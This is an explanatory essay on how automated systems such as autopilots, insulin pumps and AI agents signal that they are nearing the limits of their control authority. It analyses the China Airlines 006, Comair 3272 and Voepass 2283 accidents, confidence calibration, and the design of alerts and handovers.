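# How automated systems signal that they are nearing the limits of their competence

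## What it means for a machine to report that it is nearing its limits

Automated systems do much of their work by correcting for disturbances. An autopilot holds its heading against a crosswind, an insulin pump raises the dose when blood sugar climbs, and a software agent retries a command that failed. A system's control authority is the range within which it can act, or has permission to act. Beyond that range, it fails or hands the task to a person. A capability-boundary signal is the system's warning that it is nearing the limit of this range. Human factors researchers, who study how people and machines work together, have worried since at least the early 1980s that such warnings are missing or badly timed. The worry has returned with AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

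In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) asked how anyone can tell that an agent is having trouble with a function while it is still performing it, and how and when the agent should signal that it is nearing a limit of its capability. They were thinking mostly of cockpits, but by "agent" they meant any participant in shared work, human or machine.

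### Trouble that stays out of sight

In an example from Klein and colleagues, ice builds up on a wing or an engine slowly loses power, and the autopilot corrects for the growing imbalance without alerting the crew. This silent compensation keeps the results looking normal while the remaining margin shrinks. The crew cannot see how much the autopilot is correcting, or whether the correction is growing. When the autopilot nears the limit of what it can correct, it gives up control suddenly, and the crew takes over late or unprepared, with large swings in the aircraft's motion. Klein and colleagues call this a bumpy transfer of control, and it comes when the situation is hardest to manage. Several accidents, some of them in icing conditions, have happened this way.

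Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that automatic control in process plants can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting the changes that would reveal it, so that the trend becomes visible only when it is beyond control. She wanted automatic systems to monitor the variables they control for unusual movement, and to "fail obviously". She thought graceful degradation under strain, which engineers often praise in people, was the wrong quality to copy in a machine because it makes failure harder to spot.

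The problem has not gone away. Woods (2025), in *Risks Out-of-Control*, summarises a re-analysis by Rayo and colleagues of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. The re-analysis found that automation which compensates for the misbehaviour of other automation can carry an aircraft into unusual states that are even harder for the crew to recover from. The person who takes over may therefore have a worse situation to deal with, as well as less warning.

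Klein and colleagues' Basic Compact offers a reason for machines to warn people when they are nearing their limits. The compact is the agreement, usually unspoken, that people enter when they do something together: they will coordinate, repair misunderstandings, and tell the others if they can no longer take part. Klein and colleagues give the example of Bob, who does not know the way home from a party and follows Alice's car. Alice drives more slowly for him and avoids complicated short cuts. Bob is free to leave, but if he does so without telling her, she may circle back to look for him because she is still acting on an agreement that has lapsed. Similarly, if an autopilot reaches the end of its authority without notice, the crew may continue to act as if it were still in control.

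By 2004 some software agents already followed rules for notifying their teammates of a failure. A capability-boundary signal demands more, because the agent must give notice while it is still performing. Klein and colleagues doubted that any existing or foreseeable machine could enter the Compact as people do, and compared the best future case to teamwork with a young child. The argument holds even if they are right, because it requires only that people rely on the machine and that a designer could have built in the notice, not that the machine has promised anything.

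### Too little feedback, or too much automation?

The cognitive scientist Norman (1989) argued in *The "Problem" of Automation* that poor feedback is to blame for bumpy transfers, though people naturally blame automation itself and ask for less of it. His first case is a China Airlines 747 that slowly lost power in its outer right engine in 1985. The autopilot held the plane steady until it could correct no further. The crew then had no time to find the cause, and the plane rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it. In another case, a fuel leak made one wing lighter, and the autopilot balanced the aircraft without alerting the crew. They caught the problem because the flight engineer remarked on an odd fuel reading, which led the captain to look around and notice that the control wheel was turned to one side.

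One of Norman's three cases involves no automation. A commuter plane crashed on Cape Cod in 1979 after its captain became incapacitated during the approach. The first officer made his callouts and got no reply, but this captain hardly ever replied, so his silence did not indicate a problem. Norman uses the crash as a kind of control, and it shows that the same breakdown can occur without automation. But three hand-picked cases cannot show how often poor feedback is to blame.

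He adds a thought experiment in which a captain hands the controls to an autopilot on one flight and to the first officer on another. For the captain, both flights are automated. But a first officer who had to compensate more and more for a failing engine would probably say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". The autopilot would make the same corrections without alerting the captain.

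Human partners are less dependable here than Norman supposes. Klein and colleagues describe a simulator session, modelled on a real fuel leak, in which the captain asked the first officer, who was flying, whether he was having any trouble. He said no, which he thought was honest because he was keeping the plane level, but the captain wanted to know how hard he was working to do it. The plane was handling badly, and he was so busy controlling it that he had lost track of the conversation. The crew needed another ten minutes to establish that they were losing fuel.

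Making information available does not ensure that operators notice it. In both of Norman's autopilot cases, the control wheel had turned in plain view. In an informal simulator replay of the fuel leak, the second officer missed the wheel's position even though he had read the report of the original incident. Norman also explained that designers leave feedback out because the device works without it, so the design seems complete. He thought a general remedy was beyond the technology of his day. Any competent programmer could write a monitor for excessive rudder correction, but nobody knew how to build one that would detect unforeseen anomalies in other systems.

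Language models can now comment on their own work in ordinary sentences, but a comment alone is not feedback. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that fluent interaction does not by itself establish shared understanding or appropriate delegation.

### Three states, two of which look alike

The first officer's "no" makes sense once we separate three conditions: a system may be working normally, it may be working only with increasing effort, or it may have failed. Anyone who watches only the output will confuse the first two.

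A simple model shows why. Let *d* be the size of a disturbance, *u* the correction the system applies, and *U* the largest correction it can apply. An observer sees the error *d* − *u*. As long as *d* is no greater than *U*, an ideal controller sets *u* equal to *d*, so the error is zero. Suppose *U* is 10 and the disturbance grows from zero by one unit a minute. The error is zero after one minute and still zero after nine. It starts rising after ten minutes and reaches 2 after twelve.

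The correction, by contrast, grows from 1 unit after one minute to 9 units after nine, so the margin, *U* − *u*, falls from 9 to 1. Dividing the margin by the rate at which the correction is growing gives the time to limit, the estimated time left before the system can no longer compensate. This is nine minutes at the first reading and one minute at the second. Real controllers leave small errors, and real trends are not perfectly steady, so an attentive observer might get some hint of the limit from the output. But a better controller makes that hint fainter and the eventual failure more abrupt.

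A useful signal therefore has to draw on evidence other than results to show how close the system is to its limits. It also needs a rule for when it is sent and a recipient with the time and means to act.

### Evidence of the margin

When a machine's limit is physical, engineers can measure the remaining margin directly. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2019), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, define this margin as the distance between the control input and its limit. A control surface at 80% of its maximum deflection has 20% of its capacity left. They tested the idea on fifteen people, one of them a pilot, who used a desktop simulator with a joystick. An autopilot flew until the aircraft's dynamics suddenly worsened, and a sound then signalled the person to take over. The sound came immediately, after 1.1 seconds or after 5.5 seconds. The 1.1-second delay matched the time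 at which a model of a pilot watching the margin would have reacted.

The researchers measured how rough each handover was by how much tracking error rose from the ten seconds before the fault to the ten seconds after it. The late alert scored 216, the immediate one 82 and the margin-based one 26. These scores somewhat overstate the margin-based alert's advantage. The ten-second window starts at the fault, so the late score includes more than six seconds when the autopilot was already losing control. Over the whole run, error was nearly the same under the margin-based and immediate alerts (348 and 354, compared with 383 for the late one). A test of a milder fault, with only three people, showed no clear advantage in smoothness. The experiment therefore provides decent evidence against late handover but only weak evidence for waiting that extra second.

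A wide margin is reassuring only when the results are also good. When the autopilot flew alone, it kept the largest unused reserve but also had the largest error, because it failed to use its controls effectively.

Many tasks have no physical limit that a system can measure its distance from. A software agent repairing a program, for example, usually has to estimate the probability that it will succeed instead. Such an estimate can be good or bad in two separate ways, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how well the stated probabilities match outcomes. If a system is well calibrated, about 70% of the tasks it gives a 70% chance should succeed. Discrimination is how well the system's confidence separates the tasks it will complete from those it will fail.

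Suppose a system will complete six of ten tasks and fail the other four. If it gives every task a 60% chance of success, it is perfectly calibrated, because 60% of the tasks succeed. But it does not discriminate at all, because it gives the failures the same chance as the successes. If it instead gives each of the six successes 99% and each of the four failures 90%, its discrimination is perfect, because every success ranks above every failure. Its calibration is terrible, though, because none of the tasks it gave a 90% chance succeeds. A supervisor who asked for a warning whenever confidence fell below 70% would get ten warnings from the first set of forecasts and none from the second.

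Researchers commonly measure discrimination by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The constant forecast above scores 0.5, and the 99-and-90 forecast scores 1. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a constant forecast at the average success rate is perfectly calibrated but does not show which predictions are more likely to be right.

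In practice, too, fairly good calibration can go with weak discrimination. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a puzzle in which an AI picks out pieces from a person's descriptions. The model's raw confidence averaged 0.97, though only 53% of its placements were right. When the researchers separately asked the model to spread its belief over the candidate pieces, the average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 0.44 to 0.15. These answers also separated right placements from wrong ones better than the raw confidence did, but their AUROC was still only 0.65. Discrimination is harder to supply in a warning signal than calibration, because a supervisor can use past outcomes to correct confidence that runs too high, but no simple correction will separate failures that the system has ranked among its successes.

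### When to speak, and to whom

A system that measures its margin or confidence usually signals when that measure reaches a threshold. It can send a signal when no help was needed (a false alarm) or fail to send one when help was needed (a miss). Klein and colleagues claim that designers inevitably set thresholds too early, so the system signals too often, or too late, so it signals too rarely. "Inevitably" is a strong word, and whether it holds depends on arithmetic that comes later, but the practical complaint is well founded. Designers have added sounds that play whenever the automation is active, and operators usually remove them as a nuisance. Norman had the same objection to cockpits in which each instrument has its own single threshold and its own buzzer.

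One alternative is a continuous cue that demands little attention. Klein and colleagues point to work by Sarter and others on signalling automation activity through touch, which lets a pilot stay loosely aware of the activity and attend to it only when it seems unusual. Another alternative is to consider what the receiver is doing. In NASA's mission control, controllers listen to a colleague's voice channel to judge how busy they are before interrupting.

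A signal's usefulness also depends on the person who receives it. As Mirsky and colleagues note, escalation (passing a decision or task to a person or a more capable system) achieves little if the person lacks the context, time or expertise to deal with it, and repeated requests for approval are themselves a burden. Even when a warning is well placed, people may still accept the error. Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recordings of the puzzle task. Those who saw only the AI's ordinary message accepted 78% of its wrong placements. Acceptance fell to 36% when the message described the piece precisely and expressed doubt on turns that the researchers knew to be wrong. That is close to the best any signal could do, since no real system has the correct answers to check itself against. When the model's own uncertainty determined where the doubt appeared, people deferred to it but did not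 make better decisions.

The last condition is that the report must come early enough for a handover to prevent the harm. The point of no return, after which a handover can no longer do so, can arrive well before the system reaches its own limit. The participants in the flight simulator needed about one second to respond to the sound, but they were waiting for it and had only one thing to do. Bainbridge reports that operators of manually controlled plants may come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing. Someone who must act sooner than that acts on minimal information. Lin and colleagues similarly conclude that, for language-model agents, a confidence score at the final step comes too late because the estimate is needed while the task is still running.

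## Aircraft autopilots: silent correction and graded ice warnings

Norman used the 1985 China Airlines accident to argue for better feedback. In that accident, three minutes and forty seconds passed between the first engine trouble and the captain switching off the autopilot. The official investigation found that the crew knew about the engine trouble almost from the start, but did not know how much the autopilot was compensating for it. Norman, in his short account, wrote instead that they had no time to find the cause.

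### China Airlines Flight 006

The aircraft, a Boeing 747SP with 274 people on board, was cruising on autopilot at 41,000 feet, about 300 nautical miles from San Francisco. Recorder data in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) show that its speed varied in light turbulence. An automatic system throttled back all four engines and then throttled them up again. Three sped up, but the fourth, on the outside of the right wing, kept running but did not speed up, and it went out about a minute and a half later. Its fuel control was worn by about four thousandths of an inch, which left the engine slightly short of fuel, and the engine was probably also supplying most of the compressed air for the air conditioning.

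With the outer right engine dead, the aircraft tended to yaw (swing) to the right and then roll the same way. Boeing trained pilots to counter this mainly with the rudder, the movable surface on the tail fin, and to turn the control wheel only a little. But the autopilot could not move the rudder. It could use only the ailerons and spoilers, wing panels that make the aircraft roll, and could turn the control wheel no more than about 23 degrees. So it rolled the aircraft to the left, but correcting the yaw required left rudder.

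| Time | Airspeed (knots) | Control wheel | Bank of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | about 250 | 7° left | about 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | 243 | about 20° left | about 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | falling | 22.9° left (the limit) | about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | falling | near the limit | level |
| 10:14:33 | 225 | near the limit | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 221 | 20° left, autopilot switched off | 64° right |

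For more than a minute, the aircraft's slight left bank barely changed while the wheel turned from 7 degrees to its limit. There was no alert when the autopilot could turn the wheel no further. It stayed on, with the wheel close to the stop, and the aircraft rolled slowly through level and to the right.

The captain was watching the airspeed, which had been falling since the engine went out. He released the autopilot's altitude hold and used a small dial to lower the nose. When the speed kept falling, he switched the autopilot off so that he could push the nose down faster. The wheel returned to centre over the next three or four seconds, which removed what was left of the autopilot's correction. Ten seconds after he switched it off, the recorder showed the wheel turned 59 degrees to the right, the direction in which the aircraft was already rolling. The NTSB concluded that the captain had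 become disoriented and had probably made the situation worse.

The aircraft rolled over and fell more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds. Both pilots saw the instruments that show the aircraft's angle to the horizon turn on their sides and thought the instruments had failed. The captain regained control only after the aircraft came out of cloud at about 11,000 feet. Two people were seriously injured, and the dive tore large pieces off the tail.

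Most of what the captain could see before the upset looked normal. The heading drifted only about 4 degrees in nearly three minutes, and for much of that time the horizon instrument showed the wings level or banked slightly left. Apart from the airspeed, only the control wheel showed that control was getting worse. The wheel was not part of the captain's usual instrument scan, and his hands were not on it. The falling airspeed was a real symptom, but he treated it as a separate problem, and it distracted him from the growing bank.

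The autopilot's correction also worsened the problem it was masking. Holding the wings level without rudder made the aircraft fly slightly sideways, which increased drag and slowed it further. As the speed fell, the autopilot had to turn the wheel more, so its remaining margin shrank faster than it would have from the engine failure alone.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the malfunction and his failure to monitor his instruments, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. It made no recommendations. It had good reason to think the crew could have prevented the accident. Losing one engine in cruise does not count as an emergency on a 747. Boeing's training taught pilots to respond by trimming the rudder until the wheel was roughly centred and then disconnecting the autopilot. The same engine had also lost thrust on two flights in the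 previous four days without further trouble.

But the NTSB also wrote that the autopilot "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control", and it cited research showing that people monitor poorly and need time to take over from a machine. If that is right, asking captains to watch more carefully is a weak remedy. The investigators thought the captain should have flown by hand from the start, because he would have felt how much correction the aircraft needed. That would probably have worked, but they acknowledged that it would also have been harder and taken more of his attention while he was supervising an engine restart.

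The position of the wheel gave the same information more simply. By 10:13:10 the autopilot was using about 87% of the deflection available to it, 33 seconds before it reached the limit and 100 seconds before the captain disconnected it. An alert at that point would have needed to ignore brief, large corrections in turbulence, but this correction had been growing for half a minute. This Day in Aviation's *19 February 1985* reproduces an official finding that keeping the aircraft level took more than the autopilot's lateral control authority.

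### Comair Flight 3272

Ice can produce the same pattern without any engine failure. On 9 January 1997 Comair Flight 3272, an Embraer EMB-120 turboprop, crashed near Monroe, Michigan, while descending towards Detroit on autopilot, killing all 29 people on board. US investigators concluded that a thin, rough layer of ice had formed on the wings as the aircraft slowed. In a left turn, the autopilot had to turn the control wheel further and further to the right to stop the bank from steepening. When the bank passed 45 degrees, the autopilot disconnected automatically and left the pilots with an aircraft already rolling out of control.

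The investigators thought that pilots flying by hand would probably have felt the growing force in the wheel and increased their speed. They also recommended a warning sound for any bank steeper than the autopilot would command. The main difference from the China Airlines case is that the 747's autopilot stayed on after reaching its limit and the captain chose when to disconnect it, while Comair's crew could not choose when to take over.

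### How an aircraft can measure the effect of ice

On 9 August 2024, Voepass Flight 2283, an ATR 72 turboprop flying from Cascavel to São Paulo, stalled in icing conditions and crashed in the town of Vinhedo, killing all 62 people on board. Unlike the crews of the two earlier flights, its pilots had received warnings. The July 2026 final report by Brazil's accident investigation centre, CENIPA, describes the warning system and what the crew did as it sounded.

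Ice on a wing increases drag, reduces lift and raises the speed at which the aircraft stalls. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. An autopilot holding altitude makes up for the lift lost to ice by raising the nose. This increases the angle between the wing and the air, called the angle of attack, and creates still more drag. Unless someone adds power, the aircraft slows down while its altitude still looks normal.

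Pilots do not always act on these signs. In 2005 the French aviation authority noted that some ATR crews had not followed the procedures for severe icing, either because they had not recognised the conditions or had decided to carry on. ATR responded by developing the Aircraft Performance Monitoring system (APM), which shows the crew an explicit message when the aircraft loses performance. The European regulator made it compulsory on all ATR 42s and 72s in 2009.

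The system compares the aircraft's actual drag and speed with the values it predicts for the current weight and flight conditions. To track the weight, it starts with the take-off weight, which the pilots enter after starting the engines, and subtracts fuel as the engines burn it. It calculates the actual drag from aircraft and engine data. It can issue alerts only when ice is plausible, for example because the ice detector has found some during the flight or because the outside air is colder than 10°C.

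In cruise, CENIPA gives these conditions for the three alerts:

| Alert | Drag above prediction | Airspeed | How it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRUISE SPEED LOW | more than 10% | more than 10 knots below prediction | blue light |
| DEGRADED PERFORMANCE | at least 22%, or at least 28% | 20 knots below prediction, or 15 knots if drag is up by 28% | amber light, one chime, master caution light |
| INCREASE SPEED | at least 22% | down to the minimum speed for severe icing | flashing amber light, one chime, master caution light |

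The minimum speed in the last row is 10 knots above the "icing bug", a red marker that pilots set on the airspeed indicator to show the lowest safe manoeuvring speed in ice. The system calculates this speed itself and updates it as the aircraft gets lighter. On the accident flight the crew had set the marker to 165 knots, but by the end the system's figure was 161.1, so the INCREASE SPEED message was due at 171.1 knots.

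The system alerts the crew only when it detects both extra drag and lost speed. This should reduce false alarms, since either measure alone might change for some harmless reason, but it also means that no alert can come until the aircraft has already slowed down. ATR allowed for this delay by limiting how high crews may fly in icing conditions. The limit keeps the predicted cruise speed at least 40 knots above the icing bug, so that a crew has time to recognise severe icing and respond before the speed gets too low.

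### The last minutes of Voepass Flight 2283

The first CRUISE SPEED LOW message came at 15:24:57, about 56 minutes before the stall warning. Six more followed over the next 37 minutes. The aircraft was typically flying at 190 to 196 knots when the performance system predicted about 206. Five of the seven messages came during about 41 minutes in which the separate ice detector found nothing. CENIPA thought the detector might have missed slow icing because it heats itself after each detection. The performance system had an advantage here because it measured the ice's effect on the aircraft, whether or not ice was forming on a particular probe.

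The eighth and last advisory began the final sequence. The table gives CENIPA's times to the stall warning, which differ by a second from the rounded clock times.

| Time (UTC) | Alert | Airspeed (knots) | Excess drag | Seconds to stall warning | What the crew was doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16:18:42 | CRUISE SPEED LOW | 191 | 16.5% | 148 | The captain was preparing the arrival, and the first officer was talking to the company's base |
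| 16:19:28 | DEGRADED PERFORMANCE | 185 | 27% | 102 | The first officer was talking to air traffic control |
| 16:20:57 | INCREASE SPEED | 171 | 44% | 13 | The aircraft was turning right on autopilot, on the captain's instruction |

At 16:18:24, shortly before the first of these alerts, the captain told air traffic control that the aircraft had reached the ideal point to start descending. The controller asked the crew to stay at 17,000 feet, and soon explained that another aircraft was in the way. The crew accepted this without mentioning ice or declaring an emergency. After the DEGRADED PERFORMANCE alert, they held their arrival briefing. At 16:20:04 the first officer said there was quite a lot of ice and turned on the de-icing system, which the captain said was not working. The first officer then read through the descent checklist. At 16:20:33 the controller cleared them to fly direct to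 the next waypoint, still at 17,000 feet, and promised a descent in about two minutes.

The turn towards that waypoint used up much of the remaining margin. To hold its altitude at a bank angle φ, an aircraft needs 1/cos φ times as much lift as in straight flight, and its stalling speed rises by the square root of that factor. The autopilot's target was a bank of 27 degrees, but it overshot to 32, where the aircraft needed about 18% more lift and its stalling speed was about 9% higher. The autopilot raised the nose to produce the extra lift, which increased the drag and slowed the aircraft further, and the aircraft then began to lose altitude anyway. Just before the stall warning, the crew switched the engines to a higher power setting, their first response to the loss of performance.

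The stall warning came at 16:21:09 and automatically disconnected the autopilot. The ailerons returned towards neutral, and the aircraft rolled left at about 40 degrees a second. CENIPA concluded that this roll, together with the ice, stalled the left wing. The nose dropped, and both pilots pulled back on their control columns, though the stall drill is to push forward. An automatic device pushed the columns forward, but the first officer pulled against it hard enough to uncouple the two halves of the elevator, the tail surface that raises and lowers the nose. The aircraft entered a flat spin and did not recover. Klein and colleagues' phrase "bumpy transfer of control" fits this accident almost literally, because the handover set off the roll.

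### Why the alerts did not lead to action

The cockpit voice recorder captured no remark about any of the performance alerts, and the flight data show no attempt to follow the procedures for them. Pilots can notice an alert without mentioning it, so the lack of remarks alone is only weak evidence that the crew missed them. The evidence about the faulty de-icing system is stronger.

The ATR removes ice from its wings with inflatable rubber boots along the leading edges. This aircraft's boots had been failing for several flights. Pilots had told mechanics but had not entered the fault in the technical log, and CENIPA found that the airline encouraged crews to leave faults out of the log because entries could ground aircraft. An entry would have mattered because the rules allowed the aircraft to fly with inoperative boots only if it stayed out of known or forecast icing, and the crew's weather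 documents forecast severe icing between 12,000 and 21,000 feet. During the climb, after the boots failed again, the first officer said they would have to fly at 11,000 feet to avoid ice. The recorder captured no reply from the captain, and they continued to 17,000 feet.

Each failure of the boots set off a single chime and the master caution light, as did the DEGRADED PERFORMANCE and INCREASE SPEED alerts. The crew turned off the de-icing system four seconds after INCREASE SPEED sounded, and CENIPA inferred that they had mistaken the alert for another boot failure. The timing supports this. The system had failed 39 seconds after the crew switched it on during the climb, and 77 seconds after they switched it on near the end of the cruise. The INCREASE SPEED chime came 52 seconds after they switched it on for the last time, when they might have expected another failure. A separate amber light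 identified the real cause, but the crew would have had to look at it before deciding what the chime meant.

The pilots were also busy with other tasks. The DEGRADED PERFORMANCE chime sounded two seconds after the first officer began speaking to air traffic control, in an exchange that lasted about seven seconds. CENIPA suggests that the workload may have caused "inattentional deafness", in which a busy person fails to register an audible sound. It also points to conversations earlier in the flight about the captain's personal problems. These explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them is less specific to this flight than the crew's switching off the boots after a particular alert.

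The pilots also had reason to think the alerts were harmless. On their previous flight, earlier that day, they had received DEGRADED PERFORMANCE and INCREASE SPEED together while climbing to 16,000 feet. Their speed fell to 161 knots, 6 knots below the icing bug for their weight. They asked for a lower altitude because of icing and descended with the wings level, and the alerts stopped after about two and a half minutes. According to CENIPA, performance alerts were common across the airline's fleet and other crews had also failed to act on them, so pilots had come to regard them as trivial.

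An ice alert can be correct and still be followed by an uneventful landing, and pilots who experience this often enough may learn to ignore the alerts. Better sensors would not solve this problem, because these alerts are already correct. Designers can make them rarer only by waiting until the danger is greater, which leaves pilots less time to respond.

The ranking of the alerts did not help either. The ATR has three levels of alert. A warning, with a red light and a repeating chime, signals an emergency that requires immediate action. A caution, with an amber light and one chime, signals an abnormal condition that the crew may decide when to act on. An advisory requires only monitoring. CRUISE SPEED LOW was an advisory, and the other two performance alerts were cautions. INCREASE SPEED therefore had the same rank as a fault in the boots, although it came 13 seconds before the stall warning.

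This ranking is hard to reconcile with the manufacturer's definitions, which include flight conditions "close to operational limits" among the warnings. It also conflicts with the INCREASE SPEED procedure, which required pilots to memorize its first step of accelerating to 30 knots above the icing bug. With the bug at 165, that meant 195 knots, 24 more than the aircraft had. A red light and a repeating chime would at least have been distinct from the alert for the fault the crew already knew about, but it is less clear whether they would have saved the aircraft with 13 seconds left.

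The DEGRADED PERFORMANCE alert was the better opportunity to act. With 102 seconds left, the crew could still have told the controller about the ice and started down, as they had on the previous flight. The aircraft was then losing about 10 knots a minute. A time-to-limit estimate based on a simple projection would have put it at the INCREASE SPEED threshold in about 83 seconds, close to the actual 89. If the crew had known they had less than a minute and a half, they might have responded differently to the controller's promise of a descent in two minutes.

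In its analysis, CENIPA stresses the need for training in managing attention during complex situations, with explicit communication and cross-checking between pilots. It also says Brazil should consider revising a January 2026 amendment that removed the requirement for dispatchers to send crews new weather information during a flight. Training might well help, but both pilots had passed simulator sessions on severe icing within the previous ten months.

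### The aircraft's margin and the autopilot's margin

The performance system measures how far the aircraft's drag and speed differ from their expected values, but not how much the autopilot is correcting. On the Voepass flight, the autopilot gradually raised the nose late in the cruise and adjusted the trim, which holds the elevator in position without continuous effort. In the turn, it applied more and more aileron to keep the bank steady. None of the three alerts indicated that the autopilot was making these corrections or what would happen if it stopped.

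Either margin can run out before the other. An autopilot with limited authority may reach its limit while the aircraft is still easy to fly by hand. The China Airlines 747 was in roughly this position when the wheel reached its limit. It was still in a slight left bank, and the captain could have restored control with the rudder, which the autopilot could not use. An autopilot may also have plenty of control travel left while the aircraft is running out of lift. The Voepass autopilot disconnected because the aircraft had reached its stall warning, regardless of how much control travel remained.

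A crew taking over needs to know both how the aircraft is performing and what the autopilot has been correcting. The performance alerts could warn the Voepass pilots that they needed more speed, but not that the trim was holding the nose up or that the aircraft would roll sharply when the ailerons were released. ATR's procedure for severe icing partly addresses this by instructing pilots to hold the control column firmly in case of unexpected movement and then disconnect the autopilot themselves. The handover would then have been deliberate, with a pilot already holding the controls, but the crew had to recognise severe icing first.

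### A warning before the autopilot disconnects

Geiselman, Johnson, Buck and colleagues (2013) proposed changing how autopilots hand control to pilots. Between them, they had experience as pilots, crew teamwork instructors and human factors researchers. They based their proposal on two crashes in 2009, of a Colgan Air turboprop near Buffalo and an Air France airliner off the coast of Brazil. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society summarised their two articles in *Redesign for sudden autopilot disconnection needed, say flight safety experts*. The researchers compare a sudden disconnection to a pilot who throws up his hands and blurts out "Your Plane!" to his colleague.

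US rules required a warning light and sound after an autopilot disconnected. Geiselman and colleagues want the warning to come before the disconnection, and they want the autopilot to follow the same handover protocol as a human crew, in which the pilot taking over confirms that he or she has control. In one article, they call for "context-aware logic" and offer prototypes that they believe manufacturers could build affordably with existing technology. A prototype shows that a design is feasible, but not how often crews would respond in time or how many unnecessary warnings they would get.

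The Comair accident fits the proposal well. The autopilot disconnected by itself, and its growing wheel correction was a reason to warn the crew before the bank reached 45 degrees. A warning based on the wheel would have come earlier than one based on the bank, because the autopilot's correction had been keeping the bank under control.

On the China Airlines flight, a warning tied to disconnection would not have helped the captain, because he switched the autopilot off himself and so had formally already accepted control. A useful warning would have had to come when the autopilot was running out of wheel travel, 67 seconds or more before he took over, and to show what the autopilot was doing. A pilot who is told only that a handover is coming still does not know that the wheel is hard over to the left and that the aircraft needs rudder. Human crews can explain such things to each other when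 they hand over control, and a machine that copied only their acknowledgement would omit this explanation, which is more useful.

The Voepass case is a harder test of the proposal. An autopilot could have predicted its own disconnection, since the angle of attack was rising towards a known threshold of 11.2 degrees. But the crew had already failed to act on two chimes and a series of lights, and another chime might not have helped. The useful addition would have been the proposal's requirement that the crew acknowledge the warning. The existing alerts did not require a response, so the crew could silence the chime or mistake it for a familiar fault, and the system would continue as if they had understood. If the autopilot had required a pilot to confirm that he was taking over, it could at least have detected the lack of a response.

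Designers would still have to decide what the autopilot should do when nobody answers. If it cannot disconnect without an acknowledgement, it could keep holding altitude in a turn and fly the aircraft into a stall. If it disconnects anyway, an unprepared crew has to take control at the worst moment, as happened on this flight. The autopilot could instead stop holding the altitude and the turn, level the wings and lower the nose while it waits. This would have carried some risk on this flight because there was other traffic below, but probably much less than a stall. For this option, designers would also have to let the autopilot abandon an instruction from its crew.

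Some disconnections allow no useful warning. In the Air France accident, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot suddenly lost the data it needed. A system can warn of a limit only if it can detect the limit approaching. Otherwise, the best it can do is hand over control in a stable condition and show the crew what it has lost.

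## Insulin pumps that raise the dose until they hand back control

The Voepass crew had 102 seconds between their best warning and the stall. People who use an automated insulin pump usually have hours, but they may be asleep or in a classroom when the pump hands back control. They also have to live with its alerts every day.

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose (sugar) out of the blood. Too much insulin can push glucose low enough to cause a seizure or coma. Too little lets glucose rise and, after some hours, can lead to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. An insulin pump delivers a steady background (basal) dose and larger single doses (boluses) for meals. The insulin enters the body through an infusion set, a thin tube that ends in a needle or soft cannula under the skin.

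A hybrid closed-loop pump sets the basal insulin dose automatically. A sensor under the skin estimates glucose every few minutes, and an algorithm compares the estimate with a target and raises or lowers delivery, up to a maximum. The system is a "hybrid" because users still have to enter the carbohydrates they eat. The first on the market was Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which the US Food and Drug Administration approved in September 2016. According to Medtronic's *About Auto Mode*, its target is 120 milligrams of glucose per decilitre (mg/dL), or temporarily 150 during exercise. Clinicians generally aim to keep glucose between 70 and 180.

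### Insulin that never arrives

The pump records how much insulin it pushes into the tube, but it cannot measure how much the body absorbs. The cannula may slip out, insulin may leak at the site, or the infusion set may break. Pumps can monitor back-pressure in the tube, but *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas* notes that many infusion-set faults do not trigger the pressure alarm. For example, a cannula that has come out of the skin may offer very little resistance.

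When an infusion set fails, glucose rises and the algorithm increases the insulin dose. The pump records the larger dose, but little of it reaches the body. How well this silent compensation hides the failure depends on how much insulin still gets through.

Suppose someone needs 1 unit of insulin an hour and the algorithm can deliver up to 2.5. If half the insulin leaks away, the algorithm can raise delivery to 2 units an hour. Glucose returns to its target, but the unused margin shrinks from 1.5 units to 0.5. If four-fifths leaks away, the pump would have to deliver 5 units an hour, but it stops at 2.5. Only half a unit an hour reaches the body, and glucose keeps climbing. Someone who needs *b* units an hour and absorbs a fraction *f* of what the pump delivers requires *b*/*f* units. If the algorithm can deliver at most *U*, it can no longer compensate fully when *f* falls below *b*/*U*,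 which is 40% here. Real pumps don't settle this neatly, because insulin acts slowly and people's needs change through the day.

A partial leak is therefore much like the failing engine on the China Airlines 747, in that the results stay normal while the correction grows. In a complete failure, no amount of correction helps, so the glucose reading soon shows a problem, although an underestimated lunch would produce a similar reading.

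### When the 670G leaves automatic mode

Unlike the 747's autopilot, the 670G has a rule about the size of its own correction. Medtronic's *Safe Basal* explains that the pump stops adjusting the dose after four hours at maximum delivery or two and a half hours at minimum. It then ignores the sensor readings and delivers insulin at a constant rate based on the user's past needs. It does the same if the sensor seems to be reading too low, if a fingerstick blood test differs from the sensor by 35% or more, or if sensor data stop for more than five minutes. If the user has not resolved the problem after 90 minutes, the pump switches to manual mode.

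Other alarms end automatic mode directly. Medtronic's *Exiting Auto Mode* lists one for high glucose and one for blocked insulin flow.

The timer for the maximum-delivery rule starts only when the algorithm can no longer raise the dose. If an infusion set failed at midnight and the algorithm reached its maximum at one in the morning, the pump would fall back to the constant rate at five and to manual mode at half past six. A high-glucose alarm would probably wake the user first, but that alarm is not triggered by how much insulin the pump has been delivering.

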